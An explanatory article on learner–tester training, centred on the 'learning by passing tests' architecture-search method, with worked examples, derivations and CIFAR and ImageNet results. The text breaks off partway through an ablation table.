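# Learner–tester training: teaching a model with tests that are made harder as it improves

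## What is learner–tester training, and where did the idea come from?

Learner–tester training trains a machine-learning model against tests that get harder as the model improves. The learner is the model being improved. The tester is a second model, or sometimes a rule, that picks or writes questions the learner currently gets wrong. Training adjusts the learner until it answers them correctly, then the tester looks for new failures and the cycle repeats. In *Learning by Passing Tests, with Application to Neural Architecture Search*, Du, Zhang and Xie (2020) built a version called learning by passing tests (LPT) and used it to design image-recognition networks. Language models now fill both roles. In *Code-A1* (2026), one model writes programs and another writes tests meant to break them.

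People usually judge a model by running it on a fixed set of examples and reporting the average, which can hide serious failures on rare cases. This weakness motivates learner–tester training. *Identifying Model Weakness with Adversarial Examiner* (Shu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car tested on images of a million ordinary road scenes, in which the car should keep going, and one scene with a baby in front of it. A policy of never braking gets 99.9999% of them right. Similarly, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a medical-imaging model with high overall accuracy can miss a rare but aggressive cancer every time.

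Du and colleagues apply the complaint to the design of networks. They argue that when a search procedure compares candidate designs on one unchanging validation set, a candidate can win by "cheating", which means doing well on the many easy examples and poorly on the few hard ones. The winning design then performs badly on hard cases it is given later.

Fixed benchmarks identify better models more reliably than this argument about incentives suggests, even if an average score hides where the chosen model fails. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, says they "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". For years researchers tuned architectures on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, but popular models still rank in largely the same order on it as on the far bigger ImageNet. A moving test also doesn't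 guarantee progress. The same institute's *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports a proof that "dynamic" benchmarks, which alternate between fitting models and collecting examples the models get wrong, can stall after a few rounds.

To use invented numbers, a round of LPT might start with the tester picking a hundred images from a test bank, a large collection of labelled examples. The learner gets ten wrong. That test is too easy, so the tester picks a different hundred, and the learner gets thirty wrong. The learner changes until it misses only twelve of those, and the tester goes back to the bank. In principle, this continues until the two reach an equilibrium.

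### Loss, gradient descent and the minimax problem

A very small model is enough to show what the tester changes. Suppose the model has one adjustable number, $w$, and answers every question with $w$. There are ten questions, and the right answer is 0 for nine of them and 1 for the tenth.

The loss measures how wrong an answer is. Here it is the squared difference between the answer and the truth. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly computing its slope and taking a step downhill. Starting from $w=1$, the slope of the average loss is 1.8, and a step of a quarter of that brings $w$ to 0.55. The next step brings it to 0.325, and it eventually settles at 0.1. The average loss there is only 0.09, but the loss is 0.01 on each of the nine ordinary questions and 0.81 on the odd one, which the model now gets badly wrong.

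Now let a tester decide which question counts. Whatever $w$ the learner offers, the tester picks the question with the larger loss, and the learner wants the $w$ for which that worst loss is smallest:

$$\min_w \max\{\,w^2,\;(w-1)^2\,\}$$

This is a minimax problem, in which one party tries to lower a quantity that the other tries to raise. The solution is $w=0.5$, which gives a loss of 0.25 on every question. This lowers the worst loss from 0.81 to 0.25 but raises the average from 0.09 to 0.25.

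This trade-off arises because the model is so simple. A model that could distinguish the tenth question from the rest would answer both kinds correctly, which is one reason to use the tests to change the learner's architecture and not just its weights. A worse possibility is that the tenth answer is a labelling mistake, in which case the tester has moved the model halfway towards an error. To discourage such tests, LPT adds a second term, meaningfulness, to the tester's objective.

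### Splitting the data

A low loss on the training questions proves little, because a large network can memorise them. The aim is for the model to generalise, which means doing well on examples that played no part in its training or selection. Shukla, Sinha and Hamid (2026), in *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search*, trained networks of increasing size on artificial data and plotted each network's boundary between classes. The most complex network's boundary formed small separate regions around individual training points, which classified those points correctly but risked worse results on new ones.

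Researchers therefore split their data three ways. They fit the network's weights on the training set, choose between designs on the validation set, and keep the test set for the final score. A University of Cambridge course page, *Dataset splitting*, gives the example of a student who chooses between designs on the test set instead. On its 100 items, a rival method scores 68% and the student's own scores 64%. The student changes a setting and gets 62%, then reports 77% after eight experiments. With only 100 items, chance alone can easily move a score by four or five points, so picking the best of eight results favors lucky scores as well as real improvements.

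The word "test" can be confusing in LPT because the tester draws its tests from the validation images, not the test set. For CIFAR-10, Du and colleagues used 25,000 images for training and another 25,000 for validation, and kept the official 10,000 test images for evaluating the learner at the end.

### Problems inside problems

A network design can only be judged after its weights have been trained, so evaluating each design means solving a training problem. This makes choosing a design a bilevel problem, an optimisation whose objective depends on the solution of another optimisation nested inside it. Shukla and colleagues give the example of a manufacturer setting a wholesale price. The retailer orders whatever quantity is most profitable at that price, so a sensible manufacturer works out the retailer's response before setting the price.

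Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, include an example small enough to solve by hand. The outer variable is $\alpha$, standing for the design, and the inner variable is $w$, standing for the weights:

$$L_{\text{val}} = \alpha w - 2\alpha + 1, \qquad L_{\text{train}} = (w-\alpha)^2$$

Training makes $w$ equal to $\alpha$. The validation loss is then $(\alpha-1)^2$, so the best design is $\alpha=1$, with a loss of zero. Someone who improves $\alpha$ as though the weights $w$ were fixed ends up at $\alpha=w=2$, with a loss of 1.

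DARTS, short for differentiable architecture search, uses gradient descent to choose a network's design. Earlier searches tried out designs separately, and the strongest took 2,000 GPU days with reinforcement learning or 3,150 with evolution. Liu and colleagues reduced this to a few GPU days. Each connection in their network could be one of several operations, such as a convolution, a pooling step or no connection at all. They ran all the operations and blended the outputs, using the softmax formula to turn each operation's score into its share of the blend. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, give shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. Gradient descent adjusts the scores to lower the validation loss while also training the weights on the training set. At the end, only the strongest operations are kept. Liu and colleagues then retrained the chosen design from scratch and scored it on a test set they hadn't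 used in the search.

LPT keeps nearly all of this but changes the validation loss that guides the scores. It measures the learner's loss on the examples the tester has selected, whereas DARTS averages over the whole validation set. LPT also inherits the nested optimization, which causes problems including searches that collapse onto poor architectures.

### Learning from checkable answers

The recent language-model versions mostly use a different training signal, which comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a sum or a piece of code, and earns 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a popular algorithm for this, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's average.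 If one answer in four is correct, the average reward is 0.25, so the correct answer scores +0.75 and each wrong one scores −0.25. GRPO then divides these scores by the group's standard deviation, and training makes answers like the correct one more likely.

If all four answers are correct, or all four are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, a limitation that *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) highlights. A question the learner always fails is as useless for training as one it always gets right, so the tester should not aim to make questions as hard as possible.

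### Three relatives

Curriculum learning, which the survey *Curriculum Learning* (2021) traces to a 2009 proposal by Bengio and colleagues, trains a model on data ordered from easy to hard. LPT instead selects the examples used to test the model, based on what the model currently gets wrong, and leaves the training data unchanged.

In a generative adversarial network, one model generates fake data and another tries to distinguish it from real data. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) compares the two models to counterfeiters and police. LPT also sets two models against each other, but its tester gives the learner real examples with known answers, and the aim is to improve the learner.

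Adversarial examples are inputs that have been altered slightly and deliberately so that a network misclassifies them. For example, an altered picture of a panda can look unchanged to a person but be misclassified by the network. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) was an early report of the effect. An attack of this kind searches for small changes to a single example, whereas an LPT tester searches a whole bank of examples and doesn't alter any pixels.

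### The adversarial examiner

The closest forerunner is the examiner that Shu and colleagues built at Johns Hopkins University. It acts as a tester, but there is no learner because the model it tests never changes.

A picture of a lamp depends on the lamp, $z$, and on the circumstances of the picture, $s$: where the camera is, how strong the light is, and so on. Ordinary evaluation takes the circumstances as they come. The examiner looks for the ones in which the model does worst, object by object, and averages the results:

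$$E_{\text{examiner}} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{s}\, L\big(f(g(z_i,s)),\,y(z_i)\big)$$

Here $g$ turns the object and the circumstances into an image, $f$ is the model, $y$ is the right label and $L$ is the loss. Trying every $s$ is infeasible, so the examiner proposes one, measures the loss and uses the results so far to propose the next. It doesn't need access to the model's internals. Shu and colleagues built two such examiners. One uses reinforcement learning, with a small network that picks the settings one after another and receives the model's loss as its reward. The other uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical surface to the losses seen so far and tries the settings where a high loss seems most plausible.

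They ran both on ShapeNet, a library of 51,190 three-dimensional objects in 55 classes. They rendered ten random views of each training object and trained two standard image classifiers, AlexNet and the newer ResNet34. Twelve settings determined each image. The examiner controlled nine of them, and in the reinforcement-learning version each could take 100 values, giving $10^{18}$ possible images of a single object. For each class, they tested the model on the validation object it classified most confidently. The figures below are the average probability that the model gave to the correct class.

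| Model | Examiner | Start | 100 steps | 300 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Reinforcement learning | 64.0% | 65.9% | 18.9% | 2.3% |
| AlexNet | Bayesian optimisation | 60.1% | 43.6% | 30.0% | 25.4% |
| ResNet34 | Reinforcement learning | 69.0% | 68.6% | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| ResNet34 | Bayesian optimisation | 64.2% | 54.9% | 48.1% | 45.6% |

The first column shows ordinary evaluation, where the two networks are only four or five points apart. After 500 steps of Bayesian optimisation, the gap is twenty points. The reinforcement-learning examiner finds almost nothing in its first hundred steps but is very effective after that.

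A lower score could just mean that the examiner is good at producing strange pictures, so the more convincing experiment is one where Shu and colleagues planted weaknesses for it to find. They trained a ResNet34 only on views within 30 degrees of horizontal, then let the examiner search the full range of angles. On cans, the failures it found included two large clusters, views from above and views from below, which matched the two gaps in the training data. Training on less data also made the model do worse under the reinforcement-learning examiner. After 200 steps, the probability on the correct class was 63.8% with ten rendered views per object and 18.9% with one.

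One weakness of the design is that it assumes a person could still name the object under every setting the tester may choose. Barrels and bowls were among the classes the model could most easily be made to get wrong, which Shu and colleagues explain by noting that both look like a generic round shape from below. Some of the drop in performance shown in the table may therefore come from views in which a person couldn't name the object either, and a tester whose only objective is to make the model fail will increasingly choose those views.

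Shu and colleagues ended by suggesting that the failures could be used for further training. LPT does a version of this, in that its learner changes in response to the tests, and Du and colleagues name this as the difference between the two methods. They also replaced the renderer with a bank of existing images. This removes the need for a simulator, but the tester can only find weaknesses that images in the bank reveal.

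In *Skillearn*, Xie, Du and Ban (2020) trace the method to the classroom. They present it as one of several human study habits turned into algorithms, alongside "interleaving" (switching between topics), and call the learner the "testee". The analogy is loose in one important way. Unlike a student, who goes back over the material with the weak points in mind after failing a test, the LPT learner gets a different network design and then fits its weights to the same training set as before.

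## How does the tester choose a test, and how does the learner learn to pass it?

Five parts of LPT change during training. Two belong to the learner: its architecture, $A$, and its network weights, $W$. The other three belong to the tester. An encoder, $E$, turns each picture into a list of numbers. A test creator, $C$, uses those numbers to select pictures for the test, and a task model, $X$, uses them to classify the pictures. Du and colleagues used a standard image network, ResNet-18 or the deeper ResNet-50, for the encoder and a single layer each for the creator and the task model.

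Du and colleagues gave the tester a task model to check the quality of its tests. It isn't needed for finding the learner's mistakes. The tester trains this model, a classifier, on the test it has put together, and if the classifier then does well on a validation set, they count the test as meaningful.

The architecture is by far the smallest part. LPT borrows its search space from DARTS, which designs two small building blocks, called cells, and stacks copies of them into a network. One cell keeps the resolution of the image and the other halves it. Each has 14 internal connections and eight candidate operations per connection, so 224 numbers describe the whole design, compared with a few million weights in the finished networks.

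### The three stages

In stage one, the learner keeps its architecture fixed and fits its weights to its training pictures, $D_{\text{ln}}$, in the ordinary way:

$$W^*(A)=\arg\min_W\; L(A,W,D_{\text{ln}})$$

The star marks the best weights for a given architecture, so $W^*$ changes whenever $A$ does.

In stage two, the tester keeps its creator fixed and trains its encoder and task model. They learn from the tester's own training pictures, $D_{\text{tt}}$, and from the current test, $T(C,E)$, which depends on both the creator and the encoder:

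$$E^*(C),\,X^*(C)=\arg\min_{E,X}\; L(E,X,D_{\text{tt}})+\gamma\,L\big(E,X,T(C,E)\big)$$

The number $\gamma$ sets how heavily the test counts relative to the training pictures.

Stage three is where the two models oppose each other. The learner changes its architecture and the tester changes its creator, both using the same expression:

$$\max_C\,\min_A\;\;\frac{L\big(A,W^*(A),T(C,E^*(C))\big)}{|T(C,E^*(C))|}\;-\;\lambda\,L\big(E^*(C),X^*(C),D_{\text{val}}\big)$$

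The fraction is the test's difficulty, measured as the learner's average loss on it. The learner tries to lower this loss, while the tester tries to raise it. The last part, the meaningfulness term, measures the loss of the task model and encoder from stage two on the tester's validation set, $D_{\text{val}}$. Because of the minus sign, the tester improves its score by making that loss small. The architecture $A$ doesn't appear in this term, so the term affects the learner only by changing which tests the tester sets.

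The number $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of test difficulty and validation loss in the tester's objective. When $\lambda$ is 1, making the test harder by 0.1 improves that objective exactly as much as lowering the validation loss by 0.1.

### Closing off trivial solutions

Three details of this setup exist only to stop an optimiser from reaching a good score in a useless way.

The tester's score divides the learner's total loss by the number of pictures in the test. Losses are never negative, so a tester scored on the total could maximize its score by putting the whole bank into the test. Dividing by the size turns the total into an average, which falls when easy pictures are added. But an average is highest when it contains only the largest value, so if only difficulty counted, the best test would be the single picture on which the learner does worst.

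The learner also doesn't choose its architecture in stage one, where it fits its weights. Du and colleagues point out that it would otherwise favour a very large and complex network that memorises the training pictures. The DARTS search space limits the network's size by fixing the number of cells, but the search would still favour the operations that memorise best. LPT therefore chooses the architecture in stage three, where it evaluates it on bank pictures that the weights haven't been fitted to.

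The creator stays fixed in stage two because the tester is then lowering its loss on the test. If the creator could change, the quickest way to lower that loss would be to select no pictures, since an empty test has a loss of zero.

### From yes or no to a selection weight

So far the creator has decided yes or no on including each picture in the test. With 25,000 pictures in the bank, that allows $2^{25{,}000}$ different tests, a number more than 7,500 digits long. Gradient descent can't choose among them because there is no slope between including a picture and leaving it out.

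LPT gets round this by blending, much as DARTS does with operations. The creator gives each picture $d$ a selection weight $f(d,C,E)$ between 0 and 1, and both the loss on the test and the size of the test become sums over the whole bank:

$$L(A,W,T)=\sum_{d\in D_b} f(d,C,E)\,\ell(A,W,d),\qquad |T|=\sum_{d\in D_b} f(d,C,E)$$

Here $D_b$ is the bank and $\ell$ is the learner's loss on one picture. Four pictures with weights of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0 make a test of size 2.5.

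Unlike DARTS, LPT never has to turn this blend into a definite choice, because the test has no use once the search is over. The learner is tested on the whole bank throughout, and the tester changes how much each picture counts, so it only figuratively hands over a hundred chosen questions.

### A worked example with four pictures

Suppose the bank holds four pictures, on which the learner's losses are 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 2.5. The first two are easy. The third is hard but has the right label. The fourth is an ordinary picture of a cat labelled "truck", and its loss is high because the learner classifies it as a cat.

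Give every picture a selection weight of 0.5. The test then has size 2 and an average loss of 0.925. To make it harder, the tester needs to know how the average responds to each weight $s_i$:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial s_i}\left(\frac{\sum_j s_j\ell_j}{\sum_j s_j}\right)=\frac{\ell_i-\text{average}}{\sum_j s_j}$$

A picture's weight rises if its loss is above the current average and falls if it's below. The four slopes are −0.4125, −0.3625, −0.0125 and +0.7875, so the weight rises only for the mislabelled cat.

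The third picture is the one that belongs on a good test, but it loses a little weight because 0.9 is just below the average. The mislabelled cat causes this too, by raising the average. Without it, the average would be 0.4 and only the third picture would gain weight.

The table follows the weights for four steps of size 0.4, keeping them between 0 and 1 and leaving the learner as it is.

| Picture | Loss | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
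|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.335 | 0.096 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.355 | 0.136 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard, correct label | 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.495 | 0.416 | 0.206 | 0 |
| Mislabelled | 2.5 | 0.500 | 0.815 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average loss on the test | | 0.925 | 1.294 | 1.766 | 2.227 | 2.500 |

By the fourth step, the test consists of one example, a cat mislabeled as a truck. A learner trying to pass it would search for an architecture that classifies cats as trucks.

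In the example, the tester sets each weight separately, which Du and colleagues did only in a comparison run that rewarded difficulty alone. In full LPT, the creator sets the weights using the encoder's description of each picture. That description can't include the label, since the task model has to predict the label from it. The creator therefore gets much the same description for the mislabelled cat as for any other cat, and raising its weight tends to raise theirs too. This gives some protection against stray labelling errors, although an encoder that has memorised individual pictures could still describe them differently. It gives no protection against pictures that are strange in themselves, such as blurred or badly cropped ones, because the encoder's description can reflect what is strange about them.

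### How the meaningfulness term pushes back

The main protection against bad labels is supposed to come from the meaningfulness term. To see how it works, write $\theta$ for all the numbers in the tester's encoder and task model, and $t_i(\theta)$ for the tester's own loss on picture $i$. Let the tester take one training step of size $\xi$, which moves $\theta$ to $\theta'$. If picture $i$ had counted for slightly more in that step, the validation loss would have changed at this rate:

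$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{val}}(\theta')}{\partial s_i}=-\,\gamma\,\xi\;\nabla L_{\text{val}}(\theta')\cdot\nabla t_i(\theta)$$

The dot product on the right measures whether two gradients point in broadly the same direction. It is positive when a step that lowers the loss on picture $i$ also lowers the loss on the validation set, and negative when that step raises the validation loss. Training on a cat labelled "truck" makes the tester's classifier worse at recognising cats, so the dot product should be negative. Training on a truck seen from an odd angle should help the classifier recognise other trucks, which would make the dot product positive.

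The tester subtracts $\lambda$ times the validation loss from its score, so the full slope for each weight is

$$\frac{\ell_i-\text{average}}{\sum_j s_j}\;+\;\lambda\,\gamma\,\xi\;\nabla L_{\text{val}}(\theta')\cdot\nabla t_i(\theta)$$

Return to the four pictures, with $\lambda=\gamma=1$ and a step size $\xi$ of 0.1. The dot products below are invented.

| Picture | Slope from difficulty | Dot product | Slope from meaningfulness | Total |
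|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (0.1) | −0.4125 | 0.5 | +0.05 | −0.3625 |
| Easy (0.2) | −0.3625 | 1 | +0.10 | −0.2625 |
| Hard, correct label (0.9) | −0.0125 | 4 | +0.40 | +0.3875 |
| Mislabelled (2.5) | +0.7875 | −10 | −1.00 | −0.2125 |

Now only the hard picture with the correct label gains weight, as it should. But this depends on $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ falls to 0.5, the mislabelled cat gains weight again, at +0.2875. If it rises to 10, both easy pictures gain weight, and the tester starts choosing tests that are good to learn from but not very hard.

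Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, arrived at the same dot product while working on a different problem, how to weight training examples. They noticed that methods based on the size of the loss contradict each other. Some give high-loss examples less weight because their labels may be wrong, while others give them more weight because they may belong to a rare class, such as emergency vehicles in a driving dataset. The size of the loss isn't enough to distinguish these cases, but the direction of the gradient can help. Their method takes a trial training step, calculates which examples would have lowered the loss on a validation set, and gives the rest a weight of zero.

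This only works if the validation set is trustworthy. Ren and colleagues assume a small, clean and unbiased set, and argue that without one the problem is "inherently ill-defined". LPT's experiments don't have such a set. The tester's validation set contains the same 25,000 pictures as the bank, so any wrong label in the bank is also in the set meant to expose it. Du and colleagues explain this as choosing the part of the validation set that trains a model to do best on the whole set.

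This hardly matters for a single stray label, because the mislabelled cat contributes one part in 25,000 to the validation loss and thousands of correctly labelled pictures outweigh it. But if the labellers took the same breed of dog for a cat every time, the wrong labels would be consistent, so training on some of them would lower the validation loss on the others. The meaningfulness term would then reward the tester for selecting them. The overlap also means that the tester's classifier is partly evaluated on pictures it has just trained on, which makes any test look a little more meaningful than it is.

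There is also no obvious way to choose $\lambda$ in advance. The formulas as printed divide the slope from difficulty by the size of the test, but not the slope from meaningfulness. With 64 pictures at a weight of 0.5 the divisor is 32, and with the whole bank it would be 12,500, so the same $\lambda$ can balance difficulty against meaningfulness very differently. Du and colleagues tried five values between 0.1 and 3 for both $\lambda$ and $\gamma$, using 5,000 held-out pictures, and settled on 1 for most experiments. But when they combined LPT with PC-DARTS, a cheaper version of DARTS, they used a $\lambda$ of 3 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes.

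Without its difficulty term, the tester would closely resemble a data-selection method that researchers now use on much larger models. *SkillRater* (2026) builds on one such method, DataRater, which gives every training example a weight between 0 and 1 and learns the weights that most improve performance on held-out data. *SkillRater* trains separate raters for visual understanding, for reading text in images and for science and mathematics, because a single rater has to trade one ability against another. In *Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss* (2026), a network learns to weight a language model's training data and can then score examples from outside that data. LPT's creator could also score new examples, since it computes a weight from the picture itself. These methods select data only for how much it helps, whereas LPT selects data that helps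 one model and that another does badly on.

### One training step in place of a full run

Taken literally, stage one asks for a fully trained network every time the architecture changes slightly, and stage two asks for a fully trained tester every time the creator does. That would be hopelessly expensive. LPT follows DARTS and replaces each full training run with a single step of gradient descent. For the learner's weights, the step is

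$$W'=W-\xi\,\nabla_W L(A,W,D_{\text{ln}})$$

LPT then uses $W'$ wherever the formulas call for $W^*(A)$. Since the step depends on $A$, the slope for the architecture has two parts:

$$\nabla_A L(A,W',T)\;-\;\xi\,\nabla^2_{A,W}L(A,W,D_{\text{ln}})\;\nabla_{W'}L(A,W',T)$$

The hypergradient has two parts. The first is the direct effect on the test loss of changing the architecture while the weights stay fixed. The second is indirect, because a different architecture leads to different weights, which also change the test loss.

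The small DARTS example from earlier, with its validation loss of $\alpha w-2\alpha+1$ and training loss of $(w-\alpha)^2$, shows why the indirect part matters. At the wrong answer, $\alpha=w=2$, the direct part is $w-2$, which is zero, so there seems to be no reason to move. For the indirect part, the mixed second derivative of the training loss is −2 and the slope of the validation loss in $w$ is 2, which gives

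$$-\xi\times(-2)\times 2=4\xi$$

The slope is positive, so gradient descent lowers $\alpha$ towards the right answer, $\alpha=1$. With $\xi=0.5$ the single step happens to solve the inner problem exactly, so the slope of 2 is the true one. With a smaller step, the computed slope is too small and some error remains.

The indirect part has a practical drawback. The expression $\nabla^2_{A,W}L$ is a table with a row for each architecture number and a column for each weight. With 224 architecture numbers and a million weights, it would have 224 million entries. But LPT never needs the table itself, only the result of multiplying it by one particular vector, and Liu and colleagues had already found a cheap way to estimate that. Add a tiny multiple, $\epsilon$, of the vector to the weights and measure the slope of the training loss in $A$, then subtract the same multiple from the original weights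 and measure again. The difference between the two slopes, divided by $2\epsilon$, is approximately the product:

$$\nabla^2_{A,W}L(A,W,D_{\text{ln}})\,v\;\approx\;\frac{\nabla_A L(A,W+\epsilon v,D_{\text{ln}})-\nabla_A L(A,W-\epsilon v,D_{\text{ln}})}{2\epsilon}$$

Here $v$ is the vector $\nabla_{W'}L(A,W',T)$, and $\epsilon$ is 0.01 divided by its length. In the small example $v$ is 2, so $\epsilon$ is 0.005 and the two trial weights are 2.01 and 1.99. The slopes there are −0.02 and +0.02. Dividing their difference, −0.04, by $2\epsilon = 0.01$ gives −4, the same as multiplying −2 by 2 directly.

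DARTS also has a faster version that sets $\xi$ to zero for the architecture and drops the indirect part, and Du and colleagues ran LPT on both versions. This shortcut wouldn't work for the tester, because its creator can change the validation loss only by changing what the encoder and task model learn. If either the tester's step size or $\gamma$ were zero, the meaningfulness term would have no slope. The protection against bad tests therefore depends entirely on an indirect effect estimated from one training step.

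### The algorithm

With these approximations, the method comes down to four updates, repeated until the search settles:

1. Change the learner's architecture $A$ to lower its loss on the current test.
2. Change the test creator $C$ to raise the tester's objective, which is difficulty minus $\lambda$ times the validation loss.
3. Train the tester's encoder $E$ and task model $X$ for one step on the training pictures and the test.
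4. Train the learner's weights $W$ for one step on the training pictures.

The search makes 50 passes through the data in batches of 64. If each round uses one batch, that comes to about 19,500 rounds.

The tester revises the test after every small change to the architecture, however well or badly the learner did, because none of the four lines checks whether the learner has passed. Nothing forces the tests to get steadily harder, either. The average loss on the test rises if the tester's changes have more effect on it than the learner's, and falls if they have less. "Increasingly difficult" describes what the designers hope will happen, and it makes most sense if difficulty means how hard a test would have been for an earlier version of the learner.

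There also appears to be a mistake in the published gradient for the second line. The learner's loss on the test is a sum of selection weights times losses. Changing the creator affects the selection weights directly, and also indirectly by way of the encoder, so the chain rule gives two terms:

$$\nabla_C L(A,W',T)=\sum_{d\in D_b}\ell(A,W',d)\,\nabla_C f(d,C,E')\;+\;\frac{\partial E'}{\partial C}\,\nabla_{E'}L(A,W',T)$$

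Du and colleagues print only the second term, and Xie and colleagues print the same formula in *Skillearn*. But both papers include the direct effect in the next formula, which gives the gradient for the size of the test.

The missing term matters most because through it the learner's loss on each picture determines whether that picture gains weight. In the example with four pictures, leaving the term out of the loss but keeping it in the size gives every weight the same direct slope, −0.925/2, or about −0.46. All four weights shrink together, and the easy pictures and the mislabelled cat keep the same share of the test. Information about difficulty would then reach the weights only through the encoder.

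This may only be an error in the write-up. Most deep-learning software computes derivatives automatically, and a program that differentiated the whole objective this way would include the missing term even though the paper omits it. But anyone rebuilding LPT from the printed equations would need to add the term.

### What a hard test can change

During LPT's search, the learner fits its weights to the training pictures, all of which count equally. The test changes only the 224 numbers that describe the architecture, whereas in most training methods a difficult example changes the model's weights. A design can therefore score better on hard pictures only if it helps the learner learn more from ordinary training.

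When the search ends, the tester and the learner's weights are discarded. Each of the four inner points in each of the two cells keeps the two strongest operations leading into it, sixteen in all. For the CIFAR experiments, Du and colleagues then stacked 20 cells into a new network, wider and deeper than the eight-cell one used in the search. They gave it fresh weights and trained it for 600 passes through all 50,000 training and validation pictures, including those the tester had selected, which counted no more than the rest.

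So the tester affects the final network only through the choice of those sixteen operations and how they connect. This limits how much a test can help or harm that network. A wrong label that dominated the test for a while might tip the search towards a worse operation, but the tester can't use it to train the final network to call a cat a truck. LPT rests on the assumption that a design that copes well with hard pictures in a small, partly trained network will also do so in a larger one trained from scratch on ordinary data.

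A lesson stored in the architecture can be reused on a different dataset, while a list of hard CIFAR-10 pictures would be no use for training on ImageNet. Du and colleagues took cells they had found with CIFAR-10's small pictures, stacked 14 of them and trained the resulting network on ImageNet's 1.2 million larger photographs.

### Skillearn

In *Skillearn*, Xie and colleagues generalize this arrangement to any number of learners and learning stages, followed by one validation stage. Each learning stage trains some parameters, called active, and uses others, called supporting, without changing them. The validation stage then adjusts the parameters that the learning stages left untrained. An "interaction function" describes how the models affect one another.

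In *Skillearn*, LPT is the case with two learners and two learning stages. In stage one, the learner's weights are active and the architecture supports them. In stage two, the tester's encoder and task model are active and the creator supports them. The architecture and the creator are left for the validation stage, where the interaction function is the learner's average loss on the test. *Skillearn* also generalizes two of LPT's safeguards into the rule that no parameter can be both active and supporting in the same stage.

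The general algorithm takes one gradient step for each learning stage in order, passing the result on to the later stages, and then updates the remaining parameters. Xie and colleagues apply it to one other study habit, interleaving, which has no tester. Instead, several models share an encoder. Each model trains it for a while and passes it to the next, and the last model passes it back to the first.

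## Did the method improve results, and how strong is the evidence?

Adding LPT to an architecture search lowered the error on CIFAR-100 by 0.5 to 2 percentage points. On CIFAR-10 the gains were much smaller, and two of the five search methods did slightly worse with LPT.

Du and colleagues added their tester to DARTS and four of its variants. They ran both the first-order version of DARTS, which drops the indirect part of the hypergradient, and the second-order version, which keeps it. The variant P-DARTS deepens the network as the search goes on, PC-DARTS searches on only some of the network's channels, and DARTS+ and DARTS− are designed to stop the search from collapsing onto a poor architecture. The researchers repeated each LPT experiment with ten random seeds, which are numbers that fix a program's random choices, such as its starting weights.

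The table gives the final networks' test error in percent, with standard deviations where available. These results use the smaller tester encoder, ResNet-18. The LPT researchers ran the baselines marked "re-run" themselves and copied the others from earlier papers.

| Search method | CIFAR-100 without LPT | CIFAR-100 with LPT | CIFAR-10 without LPT | CIFAR-10 with LPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS, first-order | 20.52 ± 0.31 (re-run) | 19.11 ± 0.11 | 3.00 ± 0.14 | 2.85 ± 0.09 |
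| DARTS, second-order | 20.58 ± 0.44 | 19.47 ± 0.20 | 2.76 ± 0.09 | 2.72 ± 0.07 |
| DARTS− | 18.97 ± 0.16 (re-run) | 18.28 ± 0.14 | 2.97 ± 0.04 (re-run) | 2.74 ± 0.07 |
| DARTS+ | 17.11 ± 0.43 (re-run) | 16.58 ± 0.19 | 2.83 ± 0.05 (re-run) | 2.69 ± 0.05 |
| PC-DARTS | 17.96 ± 0.15 (re-run) | 17.04 ± 0.05 | 2.57 ± 0.07 | 2.65 ± 0.17 |
| P-DARTS | 17.49 | 16.28 ± 0.10 | 2.50 | 2.58 ± 0.14 |

With the larger ResNet-50 as the encoder, second-order DARTS's error fell further, to 18.40% on CIFAR-100 and 2.68% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 pictures, so going from 2.76% to 2.68% means classifying eight more correctly. PC-DARTS and P-DARTS each got eight more wrong on CIFAR-10 with LPT, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that it didn't help there. But on CIFAR-100, P-DARTS with LPT classified 121 more pictures correctly.

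LPT also lowered the error in all four comparisons on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. For cells that second-order DARTS found on CIFAR-10, the error fell from 26.7% to 25.3% in networks of the same size. For P-DARTS cells, it fell from 24.4% to 24.2% when the search used CIFAR-10, and from 24.7% to 24.0% when it used CIFAR-100. The lowest error, 23.4%, came from running PC-DARTS with LPT directly on ImageNet, compared with 24.2% without LPT, but the LPT network was also larger, with 5.7 million parameters instead of 5.3 million.

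The ImageNet results are more encouraging than those on CIFAR-10, where the same kind of DARTS search gained only 0.04 points and the P-DARTS search lost 0.08. So LPT may find better designs whose advantages don't show on CIFAR-10 because the task is too easy. But all four ImageNet baselines are copied and none of the figures has a standard deviation, so a gap as small as 0.2 points is hard to interpret.

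The tester is a second network to train, but the searches still took little compute. On CIFAR-100, adding a tester raised the search time for second-order DARTS from 1.5 GPU days to 1.8 with the smaller tester and 2.0 with the larger one, and for P-DARTS from 0.3 to 0.5. These figures appear to cover a single search and exclude the time spent choosing $\lambda$ and $\gamma$.

### Taking the tester apart

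Du and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments that remove part of a method to see whether the results get worse. In the "difficulty only" run, the tester selected pictures for high loss but not for meaningfulness. In the "test only" run, it selected for both, but the classifier trained only on the selected test, without the ordinary training pictures.

| Version | CIFAR-100, P-DARTS | CIFAR-10, second-order DARTS |
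|---|---|---|
| No tester | 17.49 | 2.76 ± 0.09 |
| Difficulty only | 18.12 ± 0.11 | 2.79 ± 0.06 |
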